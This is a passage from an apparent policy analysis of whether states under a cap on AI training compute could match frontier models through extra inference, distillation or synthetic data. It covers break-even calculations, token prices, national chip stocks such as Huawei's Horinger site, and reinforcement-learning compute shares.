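For example, a frontier model might take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about as much as Grok 4. With 200 billion active parameters, it would use 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a task of 100,000 tokens. The capped model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and we assume it needs 100 times as much computation per task as the frontier model. The frontier model therefore takes an extra 4.99 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the capped model uses an extra 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per task, so the two break even at about 126 million tasks. If the capped model needs 1,000 times as much computation per task, they break even at about 12.5 million.

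The inputs are uncertain because developers of closed models rarely disclose active parameter counts, and the multiples of 100 and 1,000 are round numbers within the range obtained by extrapolating the measured exchange rates across the whole gap. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Break-even volume (tasks) |
|---|---|
| 60 times the inference | 211 million |
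| 100 times | 126 million |
| 1,000 times | 12.5 million |
| 2,200 times | 5.7 million |
| 250,000 times (repeated attempts alone) | 50,000 |
| 100 times, with 1,000 tokens per frontier task | 12.6 billion |
| 100 times, with 10 million tokens per frontier task | 1.3 million |
| 20 to 60 times, with a frontier run of only 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 to 42 million |

A smaller frontier run makes little difference to the break-even number of tasks, because it costs less to train but its results also take less inference to match. If the exchange rate is exactly 10, these effects cancel and the formula reduces to T₀/c₁, which is 25 million tasks here whatever the size of the frontier run.

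The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. A state that had to do all its own experiments might face ten times the training cost, which would raise the break-even volume from 126 million to about 1.3 billion. A state that could learn from others' results would pay much less. Less efficient use of chips could lower the break-even volume. Chips often do less useful arithmetic per hour when serving a model than when training one, because they spend more time idle while data arrives from memory. If they did a third as much, the break-even volume would fall to 42 million.

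### Three users

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. At the assumed 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a problem of that size takes 5.2 × 10²² FLOP. The table compares a government with five such problems to two larger users, whose workloads are also assumed.

| User | Tokens per task on the frontier model | Workload | Break-even at 100 times | Break-even at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
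| A scientific programme | 130 billion | 5 problems | 97 problems | 10 problems |
| A department with 10,000 staff, each with 10 tasks per working day | 100,000 | 22 million tasks a year | 126 million tasks, after nearly 6 years | 12.5 million tasks, after 7 months |
| A consumer service with 20 million users, each with 5 requests a day | 2,000 | 100 million requests a day | 6.3 billion requests, after 9 weeks | 620 million requests, after 6 days |

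At either multiple, the scientific programme should use more inference rather than train a bigger model, provided its current model can solve the problems at all. The problems are so large that solving all five at 1,000 times the inference would take about half as much computation as the frontier training run.

Whether the department should train a bigger model depends on the multiple. Developers now replace their best models within months, so a training run that takes six years to pay for itself is a bad investment, but one that takes seven months may be a good one. A department that doesn't know how much its staff will use the system also has a reason to start with inference, because it can stop paying if demand is low.

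The consumer service would be better off with the bigger model in either case. At the lower multiple, a year of its extra inference would take nearly six times as much computation as training the frontier model. A training cap therefore places most of the burden on services with many users and none on the scientific programme, which would have used inference anyway.

### The cheapest split between training and inference

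A developer who is free to train a model of any size can do better than either of these options. Epoch AI worked out the division of computation between training and inference that achieves a given performance most cheaply. Suppose a developer can give up β orders of magnitude of training compute in exchange for α orders of magnitude more inference, with no change in performance. The cheapest plan then spends

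α / (α + β)

of all computation on training, and the rest on inference.

If a plan uses T FLOP for training and I FLOP for inference across all tasks, then a plan with 10^(−βt)·T of training and 10^(αt)·I of inference performs equally well, for any value of t. If the original plan uses the least total compute of all these plans, the derivative of the total with respect to t must be zero at t = 0. This gives αI = βT, and the formula follows.

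If a tenfold increase in training compute lets a developer cut inference compute tenfold and get the same results, the developer should use equal amounts for each. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. It can get the same results with 10 for each, a total of 20 instead of 101. If a tenfold increase in training compute allows a hundredfold cut in inference compute, training should take two thirds of the total. For example, a developer that splits 300 zettaFLOP equally can cut the total to 283 by using about 26% more for training and 37% less for inference. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change raises the total to 315.

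In terms of the exchange rate, β is 1 and α is the base-10 logarithm of the rate. The best split puts about 40% of the computation into training at a rate of 4.5, and 67% at a rate of 100, so it is fairly even across all the rates in the literature. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI seemed to be close to this split. The company was then generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, and a modern model was trained on around 10 trillion. Each training token takes about three times as much computation as a token at inference.

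A cap on training can force a developer far from this split. Suppose the exchange rate is 10 and the developer's total compute is lowest with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same for inference. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP cuts training 500-fold, so the developer needs 500 times as much inference to compensate. Total compute rises from 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 250-fold. At an exchange rate of 4.5, the total rises about 35-fold.

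If the developer can't get more chips, the training cap reduces how much work it can do. In a related model from Epoch AI, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c plays the same role as α and is probably close to 1. If c is 1 and each developer has 10²⁷ FLOP in all, the capped developer in this example would produce only 0.4% as much as one free to split the computation equally. The gap widens as the chip supply grows, because doubling the chips lets the free developer run twice as much inference on a model with twice the training, which quadruples its output, while the capped developer's output only doubles.

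A cap also starts to matter well before the break-even volume. With an exchange rate of 10, the capped and frontier models break even at 25 million tasks, where each requires about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A mid-sized model trained with 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could do all those tasks with about an eleventh of that compute, including its training. A developer starting from nothing would want to exceed the cap for any workload above 50,000 tasks, where the capped model's inference compute equals the 10²⁴ FLOP used to train it.

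These penalties assume that the exchange holds smoothly across the whole 500-fold gap. Epoch AI's split is much safer than these estimates because it needs the exchange to hold only near the plan a developer actually chooses. If the exchange runs out partway, the capped developer can't match the frontier no matter how much it spends on inference.

### A small measured case

The ARC study by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck is a rare experiment that measured both pretraining compute and per-task compute on the same tasks. They trained two small models, VARC and TRM, on each new puzzle at test time, both with and without pretraining on a separate set of puzzles. All times are for one Nvidia A100 chip, and a puzzle counts as solved if either of two submitted answers is right.

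| Method | Pretraining, paid once | Time per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARC, large per-puzzle budget only | none | 1,717 seconds | 34.4% |
| VARC, pretraining and small per-puzzle budget | 86.5 hours | 112 seconds | 34.9% |
| TRM, large per-puzzle budget only | none | 1,374 seconds | 19.6% |
| TRM, pretraining and small per-puzzle budget | 42.4 hours | 88 seconds | 28.0% |

The two VARC methods perform about equally well, so their compute use is directly comparable. Pretraining saves 1,605 seconds per puzzle, which makes up for the compute it uses after about 194 puzzles. On the full test of 400 puzzles, the pretrained version took 99 chip-hours, including pretraining, and the version without pretraining took 191.

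TRM has no break-even volume in this sense, because no per-puzzle budget in the study made up for the missing pretraining. After about 119 puzzles, pretraining TRM would save more chip-hours than it used, and the model would still score better. Even VARC scored highest with both pretraining and a per-puzzle budget, at 40.0%, compared with 35.5% for its best result without pretraining. But with the small per-puzzle budget, raising VARC's pretraining from 86.5 to 281 chip-hours left its score about the same.

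The break-even of 194 puzzles is weak evidence about large language models because the models tested are tiny, each score comes from a single run, and the per-puzzle work is training rather than ordinary inference. But the contrast between VARC and TRM suggests that a state should check whether extra work per task can reach the required score before calculating what that work would cost.

### Current prices

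Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which covers models up to July 2026, reports that the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. These estimates include energy and a share of the hardware's purchase price, but not staff, who add a good deal more. In an older study, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of development cost to staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy, and projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Large developers can afford such sums. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

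Developers of leading closed models charge separately for reading new text, rereading text the model has already processed, and writing. The table gives prices per million tokens in November 2026, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reading | Rereading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
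| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | not given | $10 |

Agents reread the same files and notes at every step, so the price of rereading matters a great deal for them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut this price by 75% in September.

Open-weight models can be much cheaper. In AISI's runs, GLM-5.2 cost about 46 cents per million tokens and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 1.2 cents. These averages combine input and output tokens, so they aren't comparable with the table's separate prices for each.

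Token price is also a poor guide to the cost of a task. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that, at maximum effort, Astra cost only 75% more per task on a general index and about the same on a coding index, where it used a third as many tokens. Astra cost $1.67 per task on the general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

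The break-even volume is much lower at list prices than when calculated in FLOP. Suppose the frontier run costs $500 million. Writing 100,000 tokens at $40 per million costs $4. If the capped model needs 100 times the computation at the same price per FLOP, a task costs $400, and training becomes cheaper after about 1.3 million tasks instead of 126 million. On these assumptions, a FLOP bought from a provider costs about 100 times as much as a FLOP of training, because list prices also cover research, staff, idle chips and profit. A state that owns its chips can avoid some of that markup.

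A cheap open-weight model could remove the break-even point. One run of Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. If those 71 runs were enough to match Opus 4.5, a user of DeepSeek V4-Pro would never save money by paying for a training run.

Research is one of the most expensive uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. A state that gave 1,000 researchers the median amount would use $2.4 million worth a day. If a capped model needed 100 times the computation, this would rise to $240 million, and the extra cost would exceed that of a $500 million training run in just over two days. If the state's own chips supplied the computation at a hundredth of list price, reaching that point would take about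 210 working days. A national research programme could therefore break even almost as quickly as a consumer service, with far fewer users.

### Falling prices

OpenAI's 2024 preview of o3 is a well-known early example of very expensive inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the model wrote as much text as the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one ARC puzzle, which Ord thought a person would do online for less than $5. Britannica has about 40 million words, or some 53 million tokens, which would cost around $2,100 at Claude Fable 5.2's output-token price. By the end of 2026, specialised systems were solving most of a harder set of ARC puzzles within a limit of about 42 cents each.

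General models have also become much cheaper for a given level of performance. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of running all of Artificial Analysis' general index with the cheapest model that reached each of several score levels. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year. Giving more weight to the levels with the most precise trends produced an implausible 32,000-fold, because the unusually expensive o1 model distorted one level. Leaving out that level gave 27-fold. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold.

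These rates have several causes. Ruiloba Portilla names the main ones but does not measure how much each contributes. A training cap would affect the causes differently.

Better chips and serving software make an existing model cheaper to run, and a cap on training does not restrict them. Friar reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that OpenAI's first custom inference chip produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public comparison. Every system ran gpt-oss-120b, so none of the gain came from a better model. The MIRI draft's limits on research and chip speed would still slow this progress somewhat.

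The other large saving comes from training small models to do what only large ones could do before. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on its general index at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra was less than three months old, too short a time for chips to have improved so much. OpenAI may have accepted a lower profit, but the main cause is more likely a better small model. A cap would rule out any such model that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers could still improve models below the cap, though they would have no new large models to learn from.

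If chips and serving software alone cut costs threefold a year, a task that now costs a capped state 100 times as much as it would with a frontier model would take a little over four years to fall to the frontier model's current price. At the full 73-fold annual rate, it would take 13 months. A rival outside the cap would benefit from the same chips and software, so the capped state would still pay 100 times as much as the rival.

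Cheaper computation doesn't always change the choice between training and inference. A chip that halves the price of all arithmetic halves both costs, so the break-even volume stays the same. A saving that applies only to inference raises the break-even volume. If serving each model cost a third as much while training costs stayed the same, the break-even volume in the first example would rise from 126 million tasks to 378 million.

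## How much frontier-level work could a country's serving clusters do?

A state that uses inference to gain capability on each task is limited by how much computing its chips can deliver. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit suits training but can mislead for serving, because a chip running a finished model often spends most of its time waiting for data.

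### Why serving needs different hardware

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it loads the parameters from memory once and uses them thousands of times. Its arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to load the parameters and the stored record of earlier text again for every token, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

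Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it needs 0.87 milliseconds to read all the parameters, however many users it is serving. If it generates 1,000 tokens for each of 100 users with 8,000-token prompts, moving the data takes about 918 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes at most 50, so the processors are idle about 95% of the time.

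Operators can recover much of this idle time. They serve more users at once, so each reading of the parameters produces more tokens, and they process new prompts while the memory is busy with other users' answers. They also use a small draft model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model to check those predictions in one step, which multiplies output by 1.6 to 2. Even so, when Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs, it found that the racks achieved only about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and 65% of their rated arithmetic throughput.

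Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, now makes different versions of one chip for the two stages. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, while the 950DT, for work that needs more bandwidth, has 4. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made this choice because China is short of high-bandwidth memory. At an assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT offers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. On paper, a country that can't buy the best chips is therefore less far behind in generating tokens than in training. Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice. The balance of arithmetic and memory that agents need also varies widely with the task and the model, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), so no single design is best for every job.

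Serving is also much easier than training to spread over many sites. In a training run, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. A single GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a copy of Kimi K2.6 needs, so each rack can run the model on its own, and racks that serve different users need not communicate. Agents working together from two sites only have to exchange text, and 100,000 tokens come to about half a megabyte. A state could therefore pool old chips, small data centres and sites with slow connections that would be of little use for a large training run.

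### A better measure of serving capacity

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It rates chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of 8-bit compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

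Newer hardware can serve many more agents with the same power. Artificial Analysis tests this by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents and measuring how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Forkast reports that racks of Nvidia's GB300 served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200. At those rates, 170 megawatts would support about 15.6 million agents on GB300s and 0.8 million on H200s.

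A training cap doesn't forbid such gains. If a state's serving capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, three years of growth would offset the extra inference for a task that needs 100 times the usual amount. At 2.6-fold a year, it would take almost five years. But global growth in serving capacity depends heavily on new chips that some countries can't buy.

### Horinger

China is the most useful case, because it has many chips but far fewer than the United States. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100e, uses 170 megawatts for computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

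The estimate rests mainly on satellite images. Analysts counted a building as open once it was structurally complete and coloured streaks in the images indicated that its cooling-tower fans were turning. They worked out its power from the cooling equipment, and its computing speed from company statements and the chips Huawei had available. They estimated that the site grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026.

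*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. That implies about 1.2 million H100e for Colossus 2. Huawei's documents describe servers built for both training and inference, though the campus probably has many kinds of users.

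### China's total

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the whole country's compute. Aqib Zakaria added up chips from four sources and reached a median of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
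| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The rented chips are the largest and least certain item. They are also the least dependable for a state that wants to replace forbidden training, because a foreign government could cut off access. Without them, the median is about 1.8 million H100e.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked from demand and estimated that China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Because chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, these uses require about 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or between jobs, which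 puts the total acquired at 2.8 million H100e.

The two writers compared results only after they had finished, but the match is weaker support than it looks because Corvino's result depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be working. The method would give 5.6 million chips if 10% were working and 1.9 million if 30% were. The 558,000 figure is also an estimate of the chips needed for existing work, so it is little help in judging what a government could mobilise.

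Other estimates are closer to Zakaria's total without the rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit. Some datasets, such as Epoch AI's record of chip owners, give lower totals because they leave out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because so little information is public.

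The most reasonable estimate therefore seems to be that 1.6 to 2 million H100e were in China at the end of 2025. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100e in 2026 would increase that stock by about half.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) may understate China's inference capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, with slow arithmetic but fast memory. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s that China bought as only 224,000 H100e, though it notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million. The same caution probably applies to Erich Grunewald's forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected more than half of the new compute to come from Nvidia's H200, which has high memory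 bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed.

### The United States and smaller countries

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the American share would have been around 14 million. Nvidia alone will produce an estimated 23 million more in 2026. Five American companies own 71% of the world's stock, so the US government would have to rent or requisition most of what it used.

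All other countries share the remaining 18%, or about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, as marginal. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448. Each chip does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. Both countries also have commercial data centres, but public machines would be the easiest for a government to direct.

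### From chips to tasks

The earlier comparison assumed a frontier model with 200 billion active parameters and a task of 100,000 tokens, which takes 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Horinger's rated speed is 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If its chips average 20% of that, after idle hours and waits for memory, they do about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations a day, enough for the frontier model to complete 69 million such tasks. If a capped model needs 100 times as much computation to match the frontier model, the chips could complete 690,000 tasks a day, or 69,000 if it needs 1,000 times as much.

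The table applies the same assumptions to the other stocks. The last column shows how long the chips would take, at the same 20%, to match the computation of a frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Chips | H100e | Tasks a day at 100 times | Tasks a day at 1,000 times | Time to equal the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 47,000 | 4,700 | 7 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 205,000 | 20,500 | 20 months |
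| Horinger | 81,000 | 690,000 | 69,000 | 180 days |
| China, minimum for existing work | 558,000 | 4.8 million | 480,000 | 26 days |
| China, without rented chips | 1.8 million | 15 million | 1.5 million | 8 days |
| United States, end of 2025 | 14 million | 120 million | 12 million | 1 day |

The last column is also roughly the time each stock would take to reach the break-even volume. Horinger would complete the 126 million tasks in about 180 days at 690,000 a day, or the 12.5 million at 69,000 a day. The two times agree because, at break-even, the extra inference has used as much computation as the training run. Chips usually reach a higher share of their rated speed in training. If Horinger managed 40%, the forbidden run would take 90 days, and break-even would also come after 90 days of serving.

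Horinger could supply ten frontier-level tasks a day to each of 69,000 office staff at the hundredfold premium, but to fewer than 7,000 at the thousandfold premium. If all 1.8 million H100e located in China did only this work, they could complete about one task a day for every 90 people in the country at the hundredfold premium.

A scientific problem as large as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort takes 5.2 × 10²² FLOP on the assumed frontier model. If the capped model needed 100 times as much computation, Horinger could do the work in about two days. If it needed 1,000 times as much, the work would take 19 days. This single site could therefore attempt between 19 and 190 such problems a year, though the capped model might not be able to solve them at all.

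Owning the chips also keeps the cost per task low. Horinger's $6.4 billion, spread over five years, comes to $3.5 million a day, or about $5 for each task at the hundredfold premium, excluding electricity and staff. The same task would cost $400 at the list prices used earlier.

These task counts are probably optimistic, because they treat reading and writing alike and leave out most of the computation for attention over long texts. Epoch AI's study of the world's serving capacity estimates how many tokens Kimi K2.6 could write on chips with roughly 100 times Horinger's rated arithmetic. If Horinger served that model equally well for its size, it would write about 200 million tokens a second when each 1,000-token answer follows an 8,000-token prompt, 60 million with 25,000-token prompts, and 5 million with 128,000-token prompts. The simple method predicts 500 million, which is too high by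 a factor of 2.5 to 100.

The worst case is too pessimistic for most agents, because Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange with a fresh prompt. An agent that keeps the record of its earlier text doesn't have to reprocess everything at each step. ChinaTalk's rule of thumb of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour gives 16 million ordinary tasks a day for Horinger, about a quarter of the simple estimate. The rule doesn't specify a model, so this is only a rough check.

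### Waiting time

A state with plenty of chips may still wait a long time for one answer. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 100,000 tokens in about 17 minutes. If the answer needs a thousand times as many tokens, it takes nearly 12 days. More chips help only up to a point, because the model must finish each token before it starts the next.

Even 100 tokens a second is fast for a large model. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that leading commercial services ran at roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second. At 35, the two answers would take 48 minutes and 33 days. A capped model would probably be smaller and faster, which would shorten both times somewhat.

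Parallel work avoids most of the wait. If the extra computation goes into 1,000 independent attempts of 100,000 tokens each, they can all finish in 17 minutes, though checking them takes longer. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million tokens each in 88 hours, or 41 tokens a second. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed about 100 years to produce as much text as all 10,000 did.

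Many jobs divide less neatly. If a tenth of a 100-million-token job has to run in sequence, that part alone takes 28 hours at 100 tokens a second, no matter how many agents share the rest. A research programme can usually accept that delay, but it matters much more to a team defending a network against an attacker whose frontier model may need only minutes for each decision.

### Other demands on the chips

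No government could give all its chips to extra inference. In Corvino's estimate for China, business use of AI models takes the equivalent of 50,000 H100s running continuously, and recommendation systems for shopping and video take 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses take another 45,000, though Corvino has little confidence in that number. Some 300 million casual users, each writing a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100 equivalents.

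Reports from later in the year cast doubt on Corvino's assumption that four fifths of China's chips are idle. If they were, a government would have a large reserve to draw on. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes a domestic shortage severe enough to stop Huawei's plans to sell its AI chips abroad. Some chips may still be unusable for lack of buildings, software or spare parts, but those wouldn't help a government either.

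Ordinary demand is also growing quickly, with Epoch AI's measures of token use rising about tenfold a year, faster than either compute or agentic inference capacity. If everyday services absorb the new chips, a state will have to take compute from existing users to use a hundred times the usual amount on other work. The training cap would free some chips from large training runs, but Corvino puts China's entire training pool at only 128,000 H100e.

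### Fewer copies at work

Ord points out that heavy inference also reduces the number of copies of a model that can work at once. A developer that has just finished a large training run normally has enough chips to run a great many copies of the new model. If each copy needed a hundred times as much compute, the developer could run only a hundredth as many. Very capable AI would spread through an economy more slowly, because the first copies would be scarce and expensive.

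The same holds for forecasts of agent populations. In the October 8, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reports Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A hundredfold premium would reduce that to 20 million.

At 20% of its rated speed, Horinger could run about 800,000 copies of the assumed frontier model, each generating 100 tokens a second. If a capped model needs a hundred times as much compute to do the same work, Horinger could use it to do the work of 8,000 of those copies, or 800 if it needs a thousand times as much. Eight thousand would still be enough for a large research institute. Colossus 2, running the frontier model, could support about 11 million copies.

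## Could permitted clusters be used to make a better model?

Text from a serving cluster can also become training data, so a state with spare chips might use them to improve its models. Ord treats this possibility separately from heavy inference on users' tasks. A developer gives a model extra inference so that it produces better answers, then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra inference. The new model does better still when it gets extra inference, and the developer trains the next model on those answers.

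Researchers call this cycle iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the extra inference and distillation is the training. A capped state that now uses a hundred times the usual computation on every task could instead use that much only while making the training data, then run the new model with the usual amount. Ord adds that each round might take much less time than developers now leave between major pretraining runs.

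A developer can also run the cycle only once and pretrain a new model on the output, which is known as synthetic data. Ord suggests having a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, testing them and keeping the best. In subjects without such tests, a model could draft many essays, edit them heavily and assess them for originality and accuracy, or it could sort existing human text and discard the worst. Ord expects synthetic data mainly to let developers resume scaling up pretraining. A training cap would prevent that scaling, so a state under the cap would gain only better text for a run of the same size.

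### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest success of the full cycle is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned from games against itself, starting with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. A neural network reads a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
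2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. This takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds a much stronger move than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays 25,000 games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual winners.
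5. The adjusted network plays 400 test games, using search, against the best earlier version and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games, which Ord calculates was about 1,160 rounds. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

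Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search on 176 chips to beat the European champion. Distillation had therefore put a great deal of skill into the network. But by the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Even in this very successful case, the best results required extra inference on every move.

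Nearly all the computation went into playing the games. If a game averaged 200 moves, the 40-day run used the network about 9 trillion times for search. Training processed about 6 billion positions, each requiring roughly three times as much computation as one use of the network. On these assumptions, inference took about 500 times as much computation as training. A rule that counted only the computation used to update the parameters would have missed more than 99% of the total.

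Go suits the cycle unusually well. The program had the exact rules, so it could simulate any line of play and score every finished game without error. Search reliably improved on the network's moves, and because the program played against itself, its opponent improved as it did. A language model that drafts a legal argument has no such simulator, and no rule settles which of two drafts is better. If its verifier accepts some wrong answers, the next model trains on them and then produces the data for the following round.

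### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Developers of reasoning models already do something similar in small steps. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) points out that the model changes after every step of reinforcement learning. The software therefore has to keep generating new attempts, usually several for each problem, whereas pretraining uses a fixed body of text.

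The model learns nothing from many of these attempts. Group relative policy optimization, a common method, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and there is no difference to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 16 attempts in a row about 85% of the time, so learning from hard problems takes a lot of inference.

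Several teams have measured how much of the work consists of making attempts:

- Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for a training step. In their own tests, which had shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when they could run to 32,000 or more.
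- *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas that another model then tries out. In a typical step of 413 seconds, the attempts took about 300 seconds, judging them took 85 and updating the parameters took 10.

Developers accordingly use more chips for inference than for training. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system with one server for training and three for inference. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model of that name used about 14 times as much computing for inference as for training in its 7-billion-parameter version, and about 5 times as much in its 32-billion-parameter version. The second figure looks low, because the larger version used 20 servers for inference and 8 for training, and the training servers spent 75% of their time waiting for data. Without that idle time, the ratio would be about 10.

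Generation's share is much smaller when measured in FLOP. Training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it, so if the software trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. Generation still takes most of the time because chips have to wait for memory, which slows all serving. Epoch AI therefore assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. An inspector's estimate of how much of a run was generation would depend heavily on whether they measured chip-hours or FLOP.

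### How large the runs are

xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. Ord puts the model's post-training at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³, and notes that its performance did not seem to improve much as a result.

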